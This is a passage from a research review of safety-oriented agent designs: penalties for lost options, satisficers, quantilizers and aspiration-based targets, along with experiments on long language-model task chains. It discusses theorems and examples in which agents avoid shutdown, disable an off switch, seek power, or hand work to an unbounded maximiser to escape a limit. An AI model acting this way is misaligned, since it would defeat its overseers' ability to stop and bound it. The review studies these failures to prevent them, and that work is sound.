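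According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these questions when evaluating language-model agents, not when training them. *RLVP* (2026), however, adds a penalty during training for breaking rules such as "read before you mutate". In one benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, although the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without it. The penalty applies only when the agent breaks a specific rule, so it doesn't prevent the agent from losing options that no rule covers.

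Reading information can itself close off an option. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats everything an agent learns as reversible, because a developer can remove it from the model's context. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) instead tests agents on tasks where reading something can permanently prevent a change they need to make. For example, opening a competitor's sealed bid might bar a company from revising its own. An agent that always gathers more information before acting would open the bid too soon.

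### Does keeping options open mean gathering power?

The main objection to these methods is that an agent that values its own options might collect resources and resist shutdown, because money, access and staying switched on all give it more options.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that even agents with no special preference for options often have a reason to keep them. They define the power of a situation as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

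POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward available from situation s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A situation the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A situation that lets the agent choose between two situations and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3.

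One theorem concerns a fork where turning right offers a copy of everything available on the left, plus something more. Under some conditions on how the paths connect, turning right is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if any reward function's rewards are reassigned to the situations in every possible way, turning right is better than turning left in at least as many of the resulting versions as it is worse. This closely resembles Gallow's result on choices that lead to more choices.

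According to another theorem, agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time tend to end up in whichever part of the world offers more situations they can stay in. Shutdown is a single situation with no way out. If an agent could instead stay in any of 999 other situations, and all the rewards were independent random draws, shutdown would be the best outcome only 0.1% of the time, so such agents tend to avoid it.

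The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can observe completely. They also count every reassignment of the rewards equally, while developers choose rewards for a purpose. And more power isn't always useful. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to it is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

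Later work has extended the theorems and questioned their implications. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It requires only that changing a setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent towards the larger set of outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking resources from everyone else. Turner and colleagues offer the step from one to the other only as a conjecture.

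Explicitly rewarding agents for keeping options open could strengthen any tendency they already have to do so. The agent that took a customer's sushi because it might need the food later is a harmless example of that tendency.

One reply is to penalise gains in ability as well as losses, as attainable utility preservation does. In the off-switch test, doing nothing leads to shutdown. An agent that disables the switch can do far more than one that has been shut down, so it receives a large penalty. If the penalty covers only losses, the agent is not penalised for disabling the switch, and it does so.

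This worked only when the agent looked far enough ahead. The version without a model compared its options one step later, when it would still have time to disable the switch. Waiting therefore seemed to lose almost nothing, and the penalty for disabling the switch was 1 instead of about 250. Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on gains also makes desirable changes harder. For example, an office agent might refuse access to a folder that it needs for its job.

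The idle copy in the future-task method offers weaker protection. It removes the extra reward for gaining power but adds no penalty, so an agent that needs power to complete its current task would still seek it.

Another reply is that agents should protect people's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and future-task rewards both protect the agent's own options. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains language-model agents to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much the user's actions can influence what happens next. The agent doesn't have to know what the user wants. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies a similar measure to the agents themselves, which might help developers notice when an agent gains more power than its job requires.

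Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in both of their papers that empowerment can stay the same when an agent destroys one option and creates another, such as by replacing the sushi with a vase. An office agent could delete a contract, add some new files, and leave its user as empowered as before. People's options can also conflict. An agent that tried to maximize its user's options might give them access to everyone else's files.

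## Agents that aim for good enough

An agent that pays a penalty for uncertain steps or lost options still looks for the plan with the highest score. In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon described an alternative, which is to search until an option meets a set standard and then stop. According to the magazine article *The choice is yours*, Simon named this "satisficing" in a 1956 paper, combining "satisfying" and "sufficing". He was describing people, who seldom have the time or information to find the best option. An AI agent that accepts any good-enough plan is also a satisficer.

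### What a threshold changes

Suppose the company tells its agent that any plan with an expected utility of at least €750 will do. The archive plan (€810) and the duplicate hunt (€900) both qualify, so the agent can meet its goal with the archive plan, which has four uncertain steps instead of ten. A tie-breaker hardly ever matters for a maximiser, but it decides the choice here because all plans above the threshold count as tied. The company gives up €90 on average, a loss it accepted when it set the threshold.

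A threshold on expected utility doesn't screen out gambles. A plan with a 1% chance of earning €90,000 passes as easily as the duplicate hunt. If the company instead required, say, a 95% chance of success, only the drastic plan, deleting every file that nobody has opened for a year, would pass, because it frees the space almost every time. The archive plan succeeds 81% of the time, the duplicate hunt 60%, and the archive plan with the hunt as a backup 90%.

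Lowering the threshold to 80% makes the archive plan acceptable again, but deletion remains acceptable. If the agent then picks the acceptable plan with the fewest uncertain steps, it deletes the files. A threshold can leave the agent with several acceptable plans, so the company still has to decide how the agent should choose among them.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer that can change its own code may turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to reach nine, so it is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser's expected number would be at least as high, because it takes the better option whenever the two agents would choose differently. Becoming a maximiser is therefore one way to reach the threshold, and it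 may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan. A preference for fewer uncertain steps could make the agent more likely to rewrite itself, since doing so might take only one step.

The argument shows that a maximiser would do at least as well as a satisficer, but not that a satisficer has a reason to become a maximiser. Readers of the essay objected that an agent whose current plan already clears the threshold has nothing to gain. Armstrong replied that an agent that remained a satisficer might not reach the threshold.

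One reader, BruceyB, gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, who enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows she would take the nine, because nine meets her target, so before the toss she expects 8.5 on average. A maximiser would turn down the nine and get ten, so it would expect nine on average. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

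As the discussion of the example showed, Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a strategy for the whole show, because she could decide in advance to refuse the nine. She falls short because she applies the same target at every step, even though she needs ten when she wins to make up for the eight she might have got.

Some readers preferred to define a satisficer as an agent that values only its first nine paperclips. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximiser with a limit on its utility. It would have no use for a tenth paperclip, but it might count repeatedly to be more certain that it has nine. An office agent of this kind would choose the deletion over the archive plan because the deletion is more likely to free the space.

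A satisficer could also build a maximiser without changing its own code, and the maximiser might keep going after the satisficer had met its goal. An office agent could do something similar in one step, by starting a second agent and telling it to free as much space as possible. Armstrong thinks developers would need an extremely well-written ban to prevent this.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

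Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which chooses at random among good options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often a person would take it. It then follows three steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
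2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of those actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 0.1, the agent picks from the top 10% of what people might do. With q = 1, it imitates them. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions a person might take.

Let B(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The base probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to q, so it divides each by q to make them add up to 1. Every action it keeps then has Q(a) = B(a)/q, and every other action has Q(a) = 0. (If the last action would take the total past q, the quantilizer counts only part of that action's probability.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and h(a) is never negative, then

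Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose one plan in a million, weighted by base probability, is catastrophic. With q = 0.01, the agent picks a catastrophic plan with probability at most 1 in 10,000. A maximiser would always pick a catastrophic plan if that plan had the highest score.

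No other rule that keeps this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. To limit every possible kind of harm to 1/q times the base level, an agent can't choose any action a with probability greater than B(a)/q. Within that limit, it maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions the maximum probability, as a quantilizer does.

The guarantee can still be too weak to be useful. Suppose that one in 10,000 clean-ups by the company's staff destroys files worth €100,000, an average harm of €10 per clean-up. The guarantee then limits a quantilizer's expected harm to €100 with q = 0.1 and to €1,000 with q = 0.01. The second limit is more than the expected value of either the archive plan or the hunt.

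MIRI also responds to the worry that a quantilizer might build a maximiser. A quantilizer is unlikely to hand the job to a maximiser if doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution. This reply gets weaker as delegation becomes normal. Once employees routinely tell AI agents to free as much space as possible, such delegation is no longer very unusual under the base distribution.

### Why the number of steps affects the guarantee

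A quantilizer can choose a whole plan at once or choose each step separately. If it uses q = 0.1 at each of three steps, each action is at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, given what has happened so far. The whole sequence can therefore be up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. If people would carry out a catastrophic sequence once in a million jobs, the agent might do so once in a thousand.

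The limit over n steps is 1/qⁿ, so a longer plan has a weaker guarantee. The table compares the company's two plans when the agent quantilizes every step.

| | Archive plan (4 steps) | Duplicate hunt (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in probability with q = 0.5 per step | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| Highest chance of a catastrophe with a base rate of one in a million | 0.0016% | 0.1% |
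| Value of q per step that limits the increase to 100 times | 0.32 | 0.63 |

To limit the increase to a factor of 100, the agent can choose from the top 32% of actions at each step of the archive plan, but it has to choose from the top 63% at each step of the hunt. In a plan with a hundred steps, it would have to choose from the top 95% and would hardly do better than the people it imitates.

This is a reason to prefer short plans regardless of their success rates. It depends on how many choices the agent makes, not on how many steps are uncertain. If the agent quantilizes its choice of which folder to open, that step weakens the guarantee as much as any other, even though opening a folder almost never fails. A step that allows only one action doesn't weaken the guarantee, however likely it is to fail.

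The limit of 1/qⁿ matters most when harm comes from a combination of choices. Skipping the check on the archive copy is harmless while the original exists, and deleting the original is harmless if the copy is complete, but doing both can lose the recordings. If each step's harm is separate and earlier choices don't affect later ones, the total expected harm is at most 1/q times the base level, however many steps there are.

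Quantilizing whole plans keeps the limit at 1/q for a plan of any length. But the research project SatisfIA notes in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* that the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. An agent in a complex world therefore can't examine them all.

The agent could sample 100 plans from the base distribution and carry out the best one. The chance that a particular plan is among the 100 is at most 100 times its base probability, so the guarantee is the same as for q = 0.01. A language model could easily write 100 plans for clearing a drive, but the agent would have to predict how well each would work. It would also have to stick to the plan it chose, including that plan's instructions for handling surprises. If it drew 100 new plans after every step, the factors of 100 would multiply again.

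### When the base distribution misleads

The guarantee assumes that the utility function leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, also considers hidden benefits. Suppose the hidden effects of people's plans average zero, and no plan has a hidden benefit above €1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards 90% of those plans. If every discarded plan had a hidden benefit of €1,000, the plans it kept would have an average hidden loss of €9,000. If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, Carey shows that only pure imitation has any guarantee.

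Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where maximising the stated reward leads to the wrong behaviour. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly but was rewarded for being further right, and the reward-maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which an agent can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumes the designer does not want. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the recorded human attempts with the highest stated reward, out of 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

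The quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents on the intended goal in all three tasks. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than an agent that imitated all the attempts, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The agents only approximated the ideal quantilizer because they had to learn to copy a limited number of recordings. The experiments are better evidence against maximising a flawed reward than for quantilizing instead of imitating.

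The source of the base distribution also matters. Developers usually can't observe every plan a trusted person might choose, so they train a model to predict that person. Suppose no employee would wipe the whole drive. A model trained on 10,000 clean-ups without such a deletion might still assign it a probability of about one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then wipe the drive in up to 1% of jobs.

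Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, study this problem for a related safeguard that developers of language models use. While training a model to earn rewards, they penalise it for moving away from a base model that predicts text. The penalty uses the KL divergence:

KL = Σ Q(a) × ln(Q(a) / B(a))

Here Q is the trained model's behaviour and B is the base model's. Cohen and colleagues show that if the base model only predicts what a trusted agent would do, this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

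Even with a perfect base model, a limit on KL divergence is looser than a quantilizer's limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln(100), or about 4.6. Another agent with the same KL limit could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 38%, while the quantilizer could raise it only to 0.01%. The gap is this large because KL divergence is an average over actions, so limiting it doesn't limit the increase for each action.

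Developers could use data to decide how far an agent may depart from a trusted policy. They would start with a policy they know is safe, estimate the risk of versions that depart further and further from it, and stop before the risk exceeds what they can tolerate. They could then base q on measurements instead of guessing it, but they would still have to recognise harm in the data.

### Targets that change along the way

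Sally could have reached her target of nine paperclips without becoming a maximiser if she had raised it to ten after winning the toss. The SatisfIA project designs agents that adjust their targets in this way. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* explains the simplest version, in which the agent has to make the average of some quantity equal a target, which the project calls an aspiration.

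In the example, a household robot buys apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take the bus, which gets there before closing time only two times in three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The robot first works out the lowest and highest average number of apples each action allows. The range is 3 to 6 for walking and 2 to 4 for the bus, because a robot that takes the bus comes home with nothing a third of the time.

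Suppose the target is 3.5 apples. Both ranges contain it, so the robot may choose either action. If it takes the bus, it calculates where the target lies in the range:

λ = (target − lowest) / (highest − lowest) = (3.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.75

The robot then sets its target at the same relative position in whatever range it faces next. If it reaches the market, the range is 3 to 6, so the new target is 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 apples. It meets this target by buying six apples with a probability of 75% and three otherwise. If it misses the market, the target drops to zero. The average is still two thirds of 5.25, or 3.5.

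This works because the range for an action is the average of the ranges that could follow it, weighted by their probabilities, so keeping the same relative position in each of those ranges keeps the average on target. Sally's range before the toss is 8.5 to 9, and her target is at the top. After a win, the range is 9 to 10, so her target rises to 10 and she refuses the nine paperclips.

The basic algorithm tosses a coin to choose between walking and the bus, but a preference for fewer uncertain steps could decide instead. If the robot walks, it buys six apples one time in six and three otherwise, which also averages 3.5, so it can avoid the uncertain step without missing its target. The standard deviation is about 1.1 apples, compared with 2.7 for the bus.

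An exact target can also make an agent fail on purpose. With a target of 2.5 apples, the robot might roll a die, stay at home if it comes up one, and otherwise walk to the market and buy three. That makes sense for weekly shopping, where the differences even out, but not for a single important job. An agent told to succeed exactly 80% of the time would have to spoil one job in five if its plan always worked. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, replaces the exact target with a range, so the agent could aim for a success rate of 80% or more.

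*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, such as the number of apples and oranges and the total price. The target is then a region of acceptable averages. With two quantities, the agent starts from three reference policies whose average results form the corners of a triangle. It can reach any average inside the triangle by mixing these policies.

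At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely, plus one for each corner that would pull the averages towards it. For each candidate, it shifts the target region, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what that action can achieve. It then assigns probabilities to the candidates, making the freely chosen action as likely as possible while keeping the overall average inside the original region. After acting, it fits the target to the new situation in the same way. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the starting target is inside the triangle, the averages will end up in the target region.

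The quantities can also be probabilities of events. The company could ask for at least an 80% chance of freeing the space and at most a 0.1% chance that anyone loses a file they need. The second condition rules out the deletion, which a single threshold allowed. But somebody has to think of that condition, and the agent has to know that people may need old files.

### Using the remaining freedom

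Meeting a target only on average is a poor guarantee of safety. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2* points out that an agent asked to restore the average global temperature to its old level could do so by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest further criteria for the actions the agent is free to choose. It could prefer actions with less variable results, or stay close to a default policy learned from people.

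They also propose a measure called disordering potential, which is the highest path entropy the agent could cause from its current situation if it malfunctioned or wanted to cause chaos. For a situation s it is

H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a))

where H(s, a) is the highest entropy that can follow action a. Suppose an agent can keep or delete each of 1,000 folders. It could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different outcomes, a disordering potential of about 1,000 bits if we ignore the order of the deletions. An agent with access to one folder has only one bit.

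Vanhée and de Graaf's planner penalises uncertainty in the actions the agent plans to take, whereas disordering potential covers every action it could take. Logging in as an administrator may be a reliable first step in a predictable plan, but it greatly raises the disordering potential. An agent that tries to keep this potential low would therefore prefer limited access, whereas one that values its own options would prefer more access. An agent might also lower its disordering potential by deleting folders, since it would then have fewer left to disrupt.

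Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimising such a measure, because that would bring back the extremes they want to avoid. Their agent instead chooses actions at random, giving a higher probability to those with better safety scores. They argue that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This argument depends on how common harmful actions are. If most ways of meeting a target involve gaining extra access, a random choice usually will too, which is why the power-seeking results also apply to some satisficers.

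Researchers have tested these agents very little. Dima and colleagues ran their method in random simulated worlds to see how much computation it needs as the number of quantities grows. The computation seemed to grow in proportion to that number, but the tests didn't measure whether the agents caused less harm. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes an earlier version of the project that used reinforcement learning. The researchers soon ran into problems with the learning algorithms and switched to agents that already have a good model of the world. The project also doesn't yet deal with agents that get others to maximise for them, so an office agent could still hand its job to a second agent that has no target.

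## Controlled experiments on task length with language models

The success claim is easiest to test on a task that researchers can lengthen without making any step harder. If failures came only from independent errors, researchers could calculate an agent's success rate on the long version from its success rate on the short one. In experiments with language models, some agents do much worse than this prediction and others do much better.

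### One easy step, repeated

Sinha and colleagues used a task in which almost any model gets a single step right. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so every mistake is in execution.

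Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were told to keep a running total over successive turns without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. If its success rate per turn were constant, it would have to be about 95% or lower, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn. The rate fell as the run went on, even though a turn counted as correct whenever the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

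The models stayed almost perfectly accurate over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. They made more mistakes when they had to keep a running total, and more still when they also had to look up each number.

The models might have done worse because a long history is harder to use, whatever it contains, or because they were reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further each time the share of errors increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after a fully correct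 history but less accurate after one with errors.

So the models' mistakes cause further mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suspect this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, which for a text full of errors means adding another error.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or because the software deletes their reasoning after each turn, so they approach each new turn afresh. Asking the Gemma3 models to think step by step didn't help in the same way. Asking models to recheck their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checking filled up the context window.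 Showing a model only its most recent turns worked well, but only because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single answer. The researchers looked for the longest list of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the large models couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones are stronger.

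How the work was divided also mattered, but the effect differed between models. For the same total number of additions, Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns than with fewer large ones, while Gemma3-12B did best at either extreme and badly in between. A developer estimating the risk of a ten-step plan would therefore need to know which model will carry it out and how much work it will do in each turn.

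Adding numbers is a narrow test because there is only one correct path and no choice of action. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the tests with rewritten histories, because it relies on judging runs after they finished.

### A million steps without an error

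If a model's own history causes it to make errors, one remedy is to give it no history. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this remedy to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, models that tried to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

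The system, called MAKER, makes a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. The call contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the position that results. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has come up three more times than any other, then passes that answer to the call for the next move. It throws away answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these tend to come from faulty reasoning.

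Let p be the chance that a single vote is right, and suppose the wrong votes all agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right one wins with probability

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table shows the effect for a model that is right 99.9% of the time, roughly GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy when its answers were short.

| Lead required | Errors per step | Chance of a flawless run of 1,048,575 steps |
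|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long plans need surprisingly few extra votes per step to be reliable. But the voting has to happen at every small step. If each call produced 1,000 moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all 1,000 moves matched. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, a model with 99% accuracy would then cost well over 10,000 times as much to run as it would with one move per call.

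MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. It came closest to one at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. Those answers gave different resulting positions, so they counted as votes for different candidates. The vote would have been closer if they had agreed. In general, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when the researchers repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

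Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting hardly helped models keep a running total. A likely reason for the difference is that their samples all shared one history, including its mistakes, while each MAKER call starts from the current position alone. Voting also works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, and without reasoning, most models could not reliably add even two numbers to the total in one turn.

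The result may not carry over to office work, because the strategy in the prompt determines exactly one correct move at every step. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not "insight", and that open-ended steps may have uncertainty that no amount of voting can remove. In a first attempt to go beyond execution, they let agents split up multiplication problems themselves. The agents solved all the five-digit problems and reached the 95% target on six-digit ones, but these problems also have a single right answer.

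A vote measures agreement between copies of a model, which is evidence of correctness only if the model can work out the answer from the information it has. Voting could protect the company's agent from mistakes such as misreading a folder name, but it can't show whether the archive service will be working tomorrow. If the agent has no information about who uses an old spreadsheet, a hundred copies of it may agree that nobody does, even though the accountant still needs it.

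Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle, but they ruled out that approach because they wanted to study long chains of model calls. An agent that was free to choose and preferred fewer uncertain steps should write the program.

### Chains of dependent subtasks

APIFlow-Bench, where models completed 20-subtask chains more often than predicted for independent steps, is closer to office work. Wan and colleagues generated 13 simulated online services ("worlds"), each with a series of up to 20 subtasks. In a typical example, a nightly data download has failed because a login token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token and report the latest reading. Each subtask is also a separate task, so the researchers could compare short and long jobs in the same world with the same tools. They ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks.

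| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single subtasks | 93% |
| Chains of 20 subtasks, all 11 full-length worlds | 61% |
| Chains of 20 subtasks, 9 "clean" worlds | 74% |
| Independent-step prediction for the clean worlds | 41% |

The clean figure leaves out two worlds where no model completed the 20-subtask chain. In both, the grader checked intermediate steps that the instructions didn't mention. A reference solution passed, so the tasks were possible, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed because of the instructions or because they weren't good enough.

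They propose two reasons why the clean chains did so much better than predicted. One is how the chains were graded. A chain passes if the last subtask and any earlier ones it depends on are right, and most subtasks don't depend on many others. Successful runs used a median of only 14 calls for a chain of 20 subtasks, so agents evidently skipped some of the work. The prediction multiplies all 20 success rates, including those of subtasks the agent could ignore.

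The other is correlation between subtasks. A model that succeeds at the early subtasks in a world tends to succeed at the later ones, as in the example of easy and hard runs.

Wan and colleagues don't measure how much each cause contributes, and the grading artefact could be large. A prediction of 41% for 20 subtasks corresponds to an average success rate of about 96% per subtask. If only seven of the 20 counted, the same rate would predict 73%, almost exactly what the models achieved, even with no correlation between failures. The benchmark shows that multiplying the success rates of every listed subtask predicts overall success poorly, but it is weaker evidence that the steps a plan needs tend to fail together.

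Of the 219 failed runs on clean chains, 169 (77%) left the service in the correct final state and failed only when delivering the answer, by giving a wrong value, leaving out a field or never submitting the answer in the required form. Two of the nine worlds produced 167 of these 169 failures, and Wan and colleagues attribute them to the particular tasks there, so they are weak evidence that agents lose track at the end of a long job.

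This also affects the main result. In the other seven worlds, only 50 of 665 runs failed, a success rate of 92%, about the same as for single subtasks. Nearly the whole drop from 93% to 74% therefore comes from two worlds. Chains of different lengths also end with different subtasks, so an awkward final subtask can look like an effect of length. Wan and colleagues call the drop with length robust, but that seems too strong given that there were only nine worlds and two of them account for most of the drop.

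Two other results matter for an agent that gets only one attempt. Depending on the model, agents solved 85% to 92% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but solved only 42% to 86% in all five. The models differed mainly in how consistently they succeeded. The agents could also ask for clarification or report that they were stuck, but did so in only seven of the 219 failed runs. In the rest, they submitted an answer that failed the check.

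### Planning the whole route or only the next step

An agent can prefer a plan with fewer uncertain steps only if it compares whole plans. Many language-model agents instead choose one action, look at the result and choose again.

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared this approach with writing a complete plan first and revising it only when a step fails. The agents had to look up answers to questions such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. Four models worked through about 3,000 such questions from five collections, three times each, with the same tools, examples and basic instructions for both approaches.

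Neither approach was consistently more accurate, and in most comparisons their scores were within a few percentage points. The largest gaps went in both directions. Complete plans raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 58% to 75% on one collection but lowered Qwen3-235B's from 62% to 52% on another. Complete plans typically needed a half to a third as much input text, because the agent didn't have to reread everything before each step.

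Longer plans failed more often under both approaches. Otani and colleagues measured a question's depth, the longest chain of lookups that depend on one another, and its breadth, the average number of lookups that could run in parallel. For GPT-4.1 mini with complete plans on one collection of questions, each additional standard deviation of depth cut the odds of a correct answer by almost half, and each additional standard deviation of breadth cut them by about a third. This supports the success claim, although deep questions may be harder in other ways that the analysis didn't control for.

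Some step-by-step agents got stuck, although frequent checking might be expected to help them recover from failed steps. When Gemini 3 Flash worked step by step, it repeated a call with the same inputs on 29% of the questions in one collection, compared with 2% when it wrote complete plans. On another collection, where the researchers made the search tool stricter, the figures were 67% and 14%. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan pushes a model to try something different.

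In these tasks, however, the tool usually returns an error or an empty result when a step fails, so the failure is easy to detect. A lookup also changes nothing. An office agent that revised its plan only after an error message would continue after deleting the wrong folder, because the delete command would have worked.

A second experiment, in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that agents did clearly worse when they decided one step at a time. The agents answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. The result of every move was certain and every question had a route to the answer, so any failure came from the agent's choices. The simplest method picked whichever next move looked best. Beam search kept several promising partial routes but still ranked them by how good each move looked. A third method looked a little way ahead before moving.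 The fourth, FLARE, simulated routes three moves long, used their outcomes to re-evaluate the first move, made only that move, and then planned again.

The researchers set traps, which were first moves that looked best at the time but led to a bad part of the network. The accuracy column gives the average across eight combinations of model and agent software on the hardest set of questions.

| Method | Fell for the trap | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Accuracy |
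|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next move | 56% | 1.6 | 5% | 60% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% | 63% |
| Short lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% | 67% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% | 72% |

All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap, so the first choice explained most of the difference between the methods. FLARE also raised success from 61% to 78% in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and move objects.

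The traps are relevant to developers who want agents to avoid uncertain steps, because an agent that always took the most reliable next action, such as deleting a folder, would be choosing one step at a time, like the worst methods in the table.

Looking ahead worked well here partly because the agents could simulate their moves exactly. The simulated planners with poor models of their world often did better with short lookahead, and an office agent's predictions about its colleagues are probably closer to those poor models. FLARE commits to only one move at a time, which gives some protection because the agent can drop a plan as soon as a prediction proves wrong.

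There is also some evidence that agents do better when they stick to the usual tools for a task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) defines these as the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs across models. When a model succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others, the runs that stayed closer to this set were more likely to succeed. The paper treats this as a causal effect, which assumes that nothing else affects both tool choice and success. That is doubtful, because an agent that has already made a mistake may use unusual tools to repair it. If the effect is real, it favours conventional plans, as the results on imitation learning did.

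### Which plans do language models choose?

None of these experiments let an agent choose between a plan with few uncertain steps and one with many. Researchers have come close in a few ways, but no published experiment seems to have tested this choice, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for the extra-weight claim.

The closest experiment, in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), compares bold and cautious planning. In one of the paper's two tasks, an agent has to fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. A bold agent guesses all the missing connections, plans the whole route and replans when a move fails. A cautious agent relies only on connections it has seen, so it plans as far as the next unexplored room and then looks again. The bold plan depends on many more uncertain steps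 than the cautious one.

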